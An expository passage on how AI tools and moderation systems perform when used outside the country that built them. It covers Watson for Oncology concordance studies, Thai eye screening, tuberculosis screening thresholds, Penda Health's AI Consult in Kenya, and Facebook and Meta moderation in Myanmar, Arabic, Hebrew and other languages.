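A disputed border has no agreed location to check a map against. Google Maps shows all of Kashmir inside a solid Indian border to viewers in India, while viewers in many other countries see dashed lines that mark the dispute. Since 2025, Google Maps has labelled the same body of water "Gulf of America" for users in the United States and "Gulf of Mexico" for users in Mexico, and has shown both names elsewhere.

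Companies deliberately vary the borders on their maps from country to country because governments disagree about who owns the land. Sharper satellite images would not help, because the governments agree on where the land is. Showing each country its official version lets a company obey local law, but it also hides the dispute from the people most involved in it. Dashed lines would show the dispute to everyone, but in India it is an offence to publish a map whose borders differ from the official ones.

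## Clinical studies of medical AI used outside the country that built it

A patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody can see how another would have turned out. Researchers studying medical AI used abroad have therefore relied on indirect evidence. In early studies, they checked whether a system agreed with local doctors. In others, they observed a system in use in clinics or, from 2025, compared patients whose clinicians had AI help with patients whose clinicians did not.

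### Watson for Oncology in Asian hospitals

IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested treatments for cancer patients in the 2010s. IBM had loaded it with nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015. However, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*, its recommendations did not come from analyzing that text. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, taught it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. Manipal Hospitals in India therefore adopted a product that reflected the New York hospital's habits and budget.

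Hospitals elsewhere in Asia tested Watson with concordance studies, which measure how often a system and local doctors choose the same treatment. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the researchers compared these ratings with the choice of a team of specialists at a South Korean hospital. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports the same comparison for 65 Korean patients with advanced stomach cancer. Many studies count a match with either of the top two categories as agreement.

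*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects agreement rates from three other countries.

| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Lung | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| Colon | 81% | 89% (with rectal) | 89% (stage II only) |
| Rectal | 93% | 89% (with colon) | – |
| Stomach | – | 78% | – |

Other Chinese studies found less agreement. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported 73.3% for advanced lung cancer, and *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reported 66.9% for colorectal cancer. A review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, lists a Chinese stomach cancer study with 54.5% agreement.

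The two Chinese figures for lung cancer, 97% and 73%, differ far more than the Indian and Thai figures do, so the mix of patients can matter more than the country. Advanced cancers seem to produce more disagreement. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes a study of 638 breast cancer patients in which agreement was nearly 80% when the cancer had not spread and 45% when it had. The same study reports 90% agreement overall, which must use a different definition of agreement, since an overall rate cannot be higher than the rates for both groups.

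Some of the disagreement came from the change of country. In Thailand, the differences often reflected regional guidelines, and in one Chinese comparison the main reason was cost. Drug availability also matters. Yao and colleagues mention icotinib, a lung cancer drug that China has approved but the United States has not. Doctors in New York therefore had little reason to train Watson to recommend it.

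Cost can create a target mismatch. Suppose Watson recommends a new drug, but the doctor prescribes an older one because the family cannot afford the new one. A concordance study counts this as a disagreement, although the doctor's assessment of how well each drug works may match Watson's. The doctor is also weighing the family's finances, which the people who trained Watson in New York had less reason to consider.

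Agreement between Watson and local doctors does not show that a treatment is correct, because both may be wrong in the same way, especially if they follow the same international guidelines. Agreement is also more likely when Watson lists many options as acceptable. If six treatments exist and Watson lists four as acceptable, a doctor who picks at random will agree with it two thirds of the time. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Pooling makes the agreement rate more precise, but the rate still does not show whether the treatments were correct.

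The agreement rate also depends on which patients the researchers leave out. Zou, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Real Clinical Practice*, began with 300 Chinese patients with cervical cancer, but Watson supported only 246 of the cases. It agreed with the doctors on 179, which is 72.8% of the supported cases and 59.7% of all 300.

Survival would be better evidence. Mao and colleagues found a significant difference in survival between patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendations and those whose treatment did not. But nobody assigned the treatments at random. Doctors may choose gentler treatment for frail patients and cheaper treatment for poor ones, and those patients may die sooner whichever treatment they receive.

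### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google had built a system that could, in principle, produce a result in ten minutes.

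The system had already done well on Thai photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of these images were clear enough to grade, so the study did not test what would happen when a clinic took an unclear one.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The team worked with Thailand's health ministry in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Nurses often had to take photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected pictures that were too poor to grade. Patients whose pictures were rejected could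 be referred to a specialist even when the nurse saw nothing wrong, and some would have to travel a long way and miss work. The clinics sent the images over the internet, so slow connections also kept patients waiting.

These problems came from conditions in the clinics and the system's standard for rejecting images, not from the eyes of Thai patients. Poor lighting and connections create a performance gap that better rooms, cameras and networks could narrow. The rejection standard is partly a value judgment. Rejecting a doubtful image adds only a few minutes when the hospital has an eye specialist, but when the specialist is hours away, the patient loses a day's wages to the trip, and some patients will not go.

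*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger study in Thailand's screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of suspected disease, poor eyesight or images the system could not grade. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the study does not show how safe the system would be without them.

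### Thresholds for tuberculosis X-rays

Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis typically gives each image a score, and the health programme sets the threshold for a positive result. People with a positive result then need a laboratory test to confirm the disease. The World Health Organization has said since 2021 that screening programmes may use such software instead of a human reader for people aged 15 and over, and it advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally.

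Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is one reason. The software's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The chance that a positive result is right is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

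PPV stands for positive predictive value. The table shows the results of screening 10,000 people when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cases found | 90 | 900 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 990 | 900 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 8.3% | 50% |

Where prevalence is 1%, the laboratory needs 12 tests to confirm one case, compared with two where prevalence is 10%. The software is equally good in both places, but the extra tests could overwhelm a small laboratory where prevalence is lower.

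Suppose that a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 97%. At 1% prevalence, the programme misses 10 more cases and avoids 693 false alarms, so the change is worthwhile unless a missed case is more than 69 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10% prevalence, it misses 100 more cases and avoids 630 false alarms, so the change is worthwhile unless a missed case is more than 6.3 times as bad. The home country in the earlier tuberculosis example considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it should use the stricter threshold at 1% prevalence and the looser one at 10%. The target country considers a missed case four times as bad, so it should use the stricter threshold at both prevalences.

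The calculation assumes that the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new country, but they may not. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that can resemble active disease, HIV can change how the disease looks on an X-ray, and clinics use different machines. A developer's published figures may also come from an unrepresentative group of patients, just as American diagnostic algorithms have drawn mostly on patients from three states. A programme can check by giving a sample of local people both an X-ray and a laboratory test, then counting the cases found and false alarms at each possible threshold.

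### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record during a visit, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o for checking and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but may ignore the advice.

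*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda localised the tool without retraining the model. In its instructions, Penda told GPT-4o that it was supporting clinical officers in Nairobi and summarised the relevant guidelines. It also told the model not to mark a test as missing if a larger facility would normally do it, and to consider local diseases "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". Clinicians' feedback then helped Penda stop the tool from requesting tests that its clinics did not have. The share of rated responses that clinicians gave a "thumbs down" fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later.

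Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table shows results for the main period, from March onwards.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
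|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to treatment quality. Patients whom the raters judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

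The study shows that a localised tool can reduce errors, but not how much of the reduction came from localisation, because no group used the tool without its Kenyan instructions. Coaching also seems to have mattered, since treatment errors fell by only about 4% in the first month, before Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to act on the warnings. The localisation was also incomplete, and clinicians asked for the tool to cover more locally available drugs and Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

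The raters could have had regional assumptions of their own. Only 29 of the 108 were from Kenya, although all knew the setting and its resources. Doctors trained elsewhere might count a normal Kenyan treatment as an error and reward the tool for steering clinicians away from it.

A later randomised trial reduces this concern, because it found that the tool improved clinicians' records by local standards too. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Six family physicians registered in Kenya judged that clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with odds about 70% higher for each.

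The study mainly tested whether the AI tool reduced treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

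The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Penda also has unusually good quality control, which leaves less room for improvement than in many clinics. Two weeks is also a short follow-up period. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. Treating such a child early could matter a great deal without changing the result at 14 days.

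The tool's safety is less settled than the trial alone suggests. The trial's panel found no serious harm related to the tool and judged 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 cases (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes.

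Korom and colleagues report that an internal audit of 100 cases from the earlier version's first months found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases had been harmful by the same standard, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be about 3 in 10,000. Either the tool changed between the reviews or, more likely, the reviewers defined harm differently.

### Missing knowledge and unavailable care

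A language model may lack information about how to treat a disease that is rare in the country where it was built. It may also have accurate information about a disease but recommend a scan that the clinic cannot perform. More medical text could supply the missing information about treatment, but it would not show which machines and drugs a particular clinic has. Those details, like the location of someone asking for an emergency number, have to come from the user or the instructions, as they did at Penda.

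The 2024 review of Penda's records found that the model made something up in 3.4% of cases, most often by expanding an abbreviation incorrectly or getting a drug name wrong. Kenyan notes contain shorthand that an outsider could misread, such as "2/7" for two days and "2/52" for two weeks.

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that mainly tests knowledge. According to *KGARevion* (2024), it has 15,275 questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 African countries, covering 32 medical specialties. In August 2025, *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) compared ten sets of results, with scores ranging from 67% to 86%. *KGARevion* argues that its model could not have memorised the answers because it was trained before the questions came out. Newer models, however, may have seen the questions.

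A high score on multiple-choice questions does not show that a model gives usable advice, because the questions supply the options and the model has no opportunity to suggest a test that the clinic lacks. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, is a better test of this because it scores written answers. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the benchmark's global health theme as a test of whether a model adapts its advice to places with different resources, norms and diseases. But a single score for the theme combines knowledge of diseases with attention to resources, so a developer could not tell from a low score which to improve.

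A simple experiment could show whether a model gives wrong advice because it lacks medical knowledge or because it lacks information about the clinic. Researchers could give the model the same cases twice, once as written and once with a list of the tests, drugs and referral hospitals available. If the list corrects the advice, the model only lacked information about the clinic. If the advice is still wrong, the model may not know enough about the disease or the local guidelines.

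In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with local doctors and nurses in Rwanda. The models and clinicians answered 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers had recorded based on their typical cases. Experts scored a sample of the answers on 11 measures, including understanding of the local context. Every model did better than the clinicians on every measure. The best model, Gemini-2, scored an average of 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners on a five-point scale.

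The models are unlikely to have understood Rwanda better than Rwandan clinicians did. The evaluators seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers, which may have raised the models' scores on every measure. The clinicians' shorter answers lost points for omitting important information. In a real consultation, a health worker might have asked a follow-up question and received the missing detail, but the test allowed only one answer. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, also found that non-clinician reviewers preferred answers written with ChatGPT's help, particularly for their trustworthiness. People may prefer an answer they cannot follow, and neither study shows whether patients got better.

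The Rwandan results suggest that language was a fairly small obstacle for the stronger models. Four of the five models lost an average of 0.15 points when they worked in Kinyarwanda instead of English, and still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, a specialised medical model called Meditron, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. The test was easier than everyday use because linguists had corrected the transcripts and nurses had removed about a fifth of the questions for being incomplete, inaudible or otherwise unsuitable.

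## Reviews of content moderation across countries and languages

Companies that moderate social media posts in many countries face two problems. Their software and staff may misunderstand a post, and even people who understand it fully may disagree about whether it should stay online, because no test can show whether a post is hateful.

A moderation decision can pass through four stages, and assumptions from a company's home country can enter at each of them.

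| Stage | What happens | How a regional assumption can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Global policy | Staff write rules on hate speech, violence, nudity and terrorism | The rules reflect the laws, groups and dangers that their authors know |
| Classifier | A program scores posts, then removes them or sends them for review | A language may have no classifier, or one that learned from another dialect |
| Human review | Reviewers, mostly contractors, apply the policy | Reviewers may not know the country a post comes from |
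| Appeal | A user contests the decision | The user may have to argue about a policy that the company never translated |

The stages also affect one another. Companies train classifiers on reviewers' past decisions, so if reviewers often misread a dialect, the classifier learns to misread it too. This can lead to over-enforcement, which means removing posts or punishing accounts that broke no rule, and under-enforcement, which means failing to act on those that did.

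### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017, Myanmar's army killed, raped and expelled members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, after years of hostile propaganda. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not establish how much violence the posts caused, and asked for an independent investigation of that question.

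Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts in early 2015, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Three years later, the company still had no employee in Myanmar and monitored hate speech from abroad, mainly through a contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur.

Facebook's software had trouble reading text from Myanmar, a problem its engineers would rarely have met at home. Computers store each letter as a number, and most of the world assigns those numbers using an international standard called Unicode. Myanmar's dominant typeface, Zawgyi, assigned them differently, so a program that expects Unicode reads Zawgyi text as partly scrambled. Facebook's translation tool also failed on Burmese. Reuters found a post that used an ethnic slur and called for killing everyone it applied to. The tool translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow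 in Myanmar." A reviewer relying on that translation would have had no reason to remove the post.

Facebook commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess its human rights impact in Myanmar. In the company's reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted that Facebook had not done enough before 2018. Facebook had since hired 99 native speakers to review posts, stopped offering Zawgyi to new users, and changed its global policy to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence.

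In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. It found 63% of them before users reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. The rise suggests that detection in Burmese had improved a great deal, but the percentage does not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed, because it covers only the content Facebook acted on.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes 232 Facebook posts that the group found between August 2025 and July 2026 and judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. Within a month, 132 of them (57%) had disappeared. The group reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook deleted three of these, then 13 more after appeals, which left 84 posts (36%) online.

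Facebook rejected most reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. The regular timing could mean that the system automatically closes cases that have waited too long, but Human Rights Myanmar could not confirm this.

The group found the posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals, so the percentages do not describe all hate speech in Myanmar. Some users may also have deleted their own posts. Because the test covered only one country, it cannot show whether reports and appeals work worse in Myanmar or equally badly everywhere.

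Meta, Facebook's parent company, had changed its global policy in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "more speech and fewer mistakes" and said that automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations. Worldwide, deletions for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Human Rights Myanmar has no comparable test from before the change, so it cannot say how much difference the change made in Myanmar.

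The content of the posts suggests a risk, however, because a system that concentrates on explicit threats would take no action on most of them. Three quarters contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, 61% blamed a whole group for crimes or treated it as a threat, and only 1% incited imminent physical harm. The group that ran the test had reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out.

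Acting on fewer posts avoids some mistaken removals but misses more hate speech. Whether a company should do so depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as in tuberculosis screening. A company that sets one threshold for the whole world assumes that the relative harm of these errors is the same in California as in a country where hate campaigns accompanied mass killings.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

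In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to wider violence, including rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic content was increasing. Meta again turned to BSR and asked for a rapid review instead of a full human rights assessment so the work could start quickly.

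BSR found that Meta both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew. Arabic speakers experienced more over-enforcement per user, while under-enforcement was more common for Hebrew posts. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the violence.

An invented example shows how one missing classifier can produce both differences. Suppose that Arabic speakers and Hebrew speakers each write 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. The Arabic classifier removes 80 of the violating posts and 99 harmless ones. In Hebrew, the company has no classifier and relies on users' reports, which lead it to remove 20 violating posts and 5 harmless ones.

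| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 80 | 20 |
| Violating posts missed | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless posts removed | 99 | 5 |

If the Arabic classifier also misreads the local dialect and removes 2% of harmless posts, wrongful removals double to 198. Adding a Hebrew classifier would reduce the 80 missed posts, but it wouldn't reduce the wrongful removals of Arabic posts.

BSR thought this kind of misreading was likely. Palestinian Arabic is less common than some other dialects, and the classifier had learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have failed to send posts to reviewers who spoke the right dialect. Hebrew is more standardised and its speakers live mostly in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer is likely to understand the language and the context.

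BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently, but it found no sign that the company or its staff had intended to favour either side. The size of the difference is unknown because BSR considered Meta's data too unreliable to publish in detail, and nobody had measured how often posts in each language broke the rules.

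A contractor mistakenly added #AlAqsa to Meta's blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list of sanctioned groups, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Posts with the hashtag disappeared from search results. Many of them were about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve such additions.

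Each wrongful removal also added a "strike" to the user's account. Strikes could make the user's later posts harder to find, and they stayed in place unless the user appealed. Meta punished violations of its policy on terrorist and other dangerous organisations more heavily than hate speech or incitement to violence, so users were penalised most heavily for mistakes made under that policy.

In its response, Meta (2022) committed to further work on Hebrew classifiers and said it had launched one for hostile speech since the violence. Later evidence suggests that the two languages still did not receive equal scrutiny. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a press report on internal Meta documents that contained no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta replied that it has several ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

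The same documents required moderators to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but to allow "boycott Arab stores". Even a moderator or classifier that interpreted every word correctly would produce that result, so only changing the rule would fix it.

### The rule on "shaheed"

The problem with Meta's moderation of the Arabic word "shaheed" was also the rule itself. People use the word for someone who dies in a war, in an accident or as a victim of a terrorist attack, and some families use it as a name. Meta treated it as meaning "martyr", which usually implies approval in English, and removed every post it knew of that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, even news reports. Meta thought "shaheed" had probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

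The company knew that it was removing harmless posts. It began reviewing the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement, and in 2023 it asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body that reviews its moderation decisions. In March 2024, the Oversight Board, in *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, recommended ending the blanket ban. Under its proposal, Meta would remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

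- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an attack or other violent event on Meta's list.

Suppose a newspaper reports the death of a listed commander and mentions that neighbours call him "shaheed". Meta would have removed the report under the old rule, but under the new one it could stay. If the newspaper added a photograph of him holding a rifle, moderators would have to decide whether the exception for news reporting applied.

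Some groups opposed the change. CyberWell (2024) warned in *Shaheed* that the change could promote content that supports terrorism, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its remaining rules. The Oversight Board accepted that extremists use "shaheed" to glorify killers, but noted that Meta would still ban glorification, support and incitement. Participants in its consultation, including counterterrorism experts, pointed out that nobody had shown that calling a listed person "shaheed" leads to violence.

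Meta then tested the proposal on real posts from markets where people often use the word. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* reports that, in the initial results, the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. In July 2024, the company committed to adopting the new rule in full. It published no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot tell how many more harmful posts the old rule would have caught.

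Even in the consultation, 72 of the 101 written comments that the board accepted came from the United States and Canada, and 15 came from the Middle East and North Africa. The board partly made up for this imbalance by holding discussions with people from Southwest Asia and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

The new rule does not change who is on the list. Meta's list is at least as extensive as the US government lists it draws on, and since January 2024 the company has considered removing only names that are not on those lists. BSR had observed that the list affects Palestinians more than Israelis, because Hamas, a listed organisation, governed Gaza. In 2021, Meta banned praise of listed organisations even for what they did as a government, so a Gaza resident who praised the authorities for repairing a road could break the ban, while an Israeli who praised a city council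 would not.

Meta has to obey US law, which prohibits material support for foreign terrorist organisations. It is less clear how much ordinary users' speech a platform must remove under that law, and BSR recommended that Meta fund public research on the question. In December 2023, Meta replaced its ban on praise with a narrower ban on glorifying violence or hatred, which suggests that at least part of the old rule was the company's choice.

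### Reviewers and dialects

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (spoken in North Africa), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of indigenous South American languages). The three researchers worked for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation. Over 18 months, they interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

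Moderators told the researchers that they had to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day. In a seven-hour workday, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each case. Training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples, such as posts from the pages of American celebrities.

Companies often treat a language as the same everywhere. Contractors in Kenya hire mostly Kenyans, partly to avoid arranging visas, so Kenyans review most Kiswahili posts from Tanzania. Tunisian moderators may receive posts from the Gulf in an Arabic dialect they know less well. Quechua varieties differ greatly, and speakers spell the same words differently, yet some large companies rely on a few moderators to cover all the varieties.

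Moderators of Quechua content worked with a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. It included offensive terms that meant nothing in Quechua, while some harmful Quechua expressions stayed online because they had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no clear rule. Some users exploited this by writing in Quechua what they expected a platform to remove in Spanish.

In the survey, 58% of Tamil users said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42% of Quechua users, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic users and 22% of Kiswahili users. Some of the removals were probably correct, so these figures are not error rates. They also cover everything a person posts in any language, and many Quechua speakers also post in Spanish.

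### Local rules at TikTok

Better knowledge of a dialect can close a performance gap. A moderator from the Gulf, for example, can catch a Gulf insult that a Tunisian moderator misses. But both can see that a woman in a video is wearing short sleeves, and they still need a rule on whether that matters. Moderators in North Africa told Elswah and colleagues that an American platform required them to approve images they considered immodest by local standards. Whether that is a target mismatch depends on whether the platform ought to enforce those standards.

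TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, adapts some of its rules by region. Its moderators said they would remove the video of the woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but keep it if it came from Tunisia. Kenyans may post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians may not. Moderators said they often forgot which interpretation applied to which region.

Local rules also make classifiers harder to train. If a developer pools moderation decisions from the Gulf and Tunisia, short sleeves will be labeled a violation in some examples and acceptable in others. A classifier given only the video cannot match both sets of labels, so the developer has to include the country as an input or train a separate classifier for each region.

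### Caste as a missing category

A policy can also leave out a form of abuse. In South Asia, caste is a system of inherited social rank, and people from oppressed castes face harassment because of it. Hate speech rules usually protect people on the basis of characteristics such as race and religion. Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that platforms did not act on caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not list caste among these characteristics.

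A gap in the policy affects every later stage. If reviewers have no category for caste abuse, they will mark many abusive posts as acceptable, and a classifier trained on their decisions will learn not to flag such posts. Collecting more Tamil posts would then make the problem worse by adding more mislabeled examples. A user who reports the abuse may find no suitable option on the form, and the abuse will not appear in the company's statistics.

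Adding caste to the policy would not be enough. Users from oppressed castes also said that platforms left well-known slurs online even when they seemed to break existing rules, while quickly removing similar words in other languages. Companies could reduce this performance gap by using lists of such slurs that researchers in the region have already compiled, but few seem to do so.

A company can miss abuse that its policy covers if it doesn't record that abuse as a separate category. In 2021, Meta's hate speech policy covered antisemitic posts, but the company recorded only how severe each violation was, not which group it attacked. BSR therefore could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased during the violence.

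### One global rule or many local ones

Most American platforms apply nearly the same policy everywhere. Company representatives told Elswah and colleagues that this makes it possible to moderate millions or billions of posts and ensures that people who post the same thing are treated the same. It also gives the companies a reason to refuse when a government demands a special rule. Moderators found a single policy easier to learn.

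Myanmar shows how a global rule can protect minorities. Members of the UN mission were struck by how normal dehumanising language about the Rohingya had become there, and found the army actively encouraged it. A rule that followed majority opinion in Myanmar might have allowed much of the propaganda. Local rules can also silence people who want to change local norms, such as advocates of women's or gay rights.

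Governments can still influence moderation under a global rule. Many of these policies originate in US law and norms, and the US government's lists determine whom people in Gaza may praise on these platforms. A policy lead at one American company said the team considered tailoring enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or when a government applied pressure. That gives governments more influence over exceptions than ordinary users have. Elswah and colleagues leave open whether the global approach prevents interference in practice.

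Another possibility is to keep one principle and apply it with local knowledge. The UN mission recommended that platforms in Myanmar base their moderation on international human rights law, according to Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, which reproduces part of its detailed findings. Human Rights Myanmar used a UN framework of this kind, the Rabat Plan of Action, to select its posts. The framework considers six factors:

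1. what is happening in the country, socially and politically
2. who is speaking, and how much influence that person has
3. what the speaker meant to achieve
4. the statement's content and style
5. how many people it reaches
6. how likely it is to contribute to harm, and how soon.

Under this framework, a platform could remove a sentence in Myanmar and allow it in Norway under the same principle, because the same words carry different risks in the two countries. The framework would justify local differences based on danger, but not a ban on short sleeves. It is hard to apply in practice because outsiders often can't establish a speaker's intent or reach, and a moderator with 30 seconds can hardly weigh six factors.

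JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, comes closest to moderating with local knowledge. It assigns moderators to posts from their own countries and relies mainly on people instead of software. Elswah and colleagues report high user satisfaction, but the site has only three million users. It also follows each country's laws and norms, so it could end up enforcing their restrictions on speech.

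### Language models as moderators

Companies have started to use language models for moderation, including in languages with little training text. Elswah and colleagues found that companies use them for both Spanish and Quechua. One company representative said that they sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them. This surprised specialists in Quechua, who did not think the technology was ready. Translating first also risks repeating the failure in Myanmar, where translation turned a call to kill into a remark about a rainbow.

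These interviews show that companies use language models, but not how often the models are wrong. The 2026 test in Myanmar does not show this either, because Human Rights Myanmar could not tell whether software or a person made each decision.

Language models could solve one problem with local rules, which is that moderators, such as those at TikTok, forget which rule applies where. A company can give a model the relevant country's rule along with every post, much as Penda Health gave GPT-4o instructions for its Kenyan clinics. This would weaken the argument that a single policy is easier to apply. Supplying the rule would not help a model that misunderstands the post, and a model may still apply American norms after being told the country, as some did in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test.

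A company could measure both over-enforcement and under-enforcement by its models by asking speakers of each dialect to label a random sample of posts, including posts that nobody had reported, and comparing their labels with the models' decisions. The Oversight Board made a less demanding request. It asked Meta to publish the accuracy of its existing classifiers for dangerous organisations in a form that allowed comparison between languages or regions. Meta replied that "due to a number of limitations" it did not intend to collect and share this data.

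## Language models compared with opinion surveys from many countries

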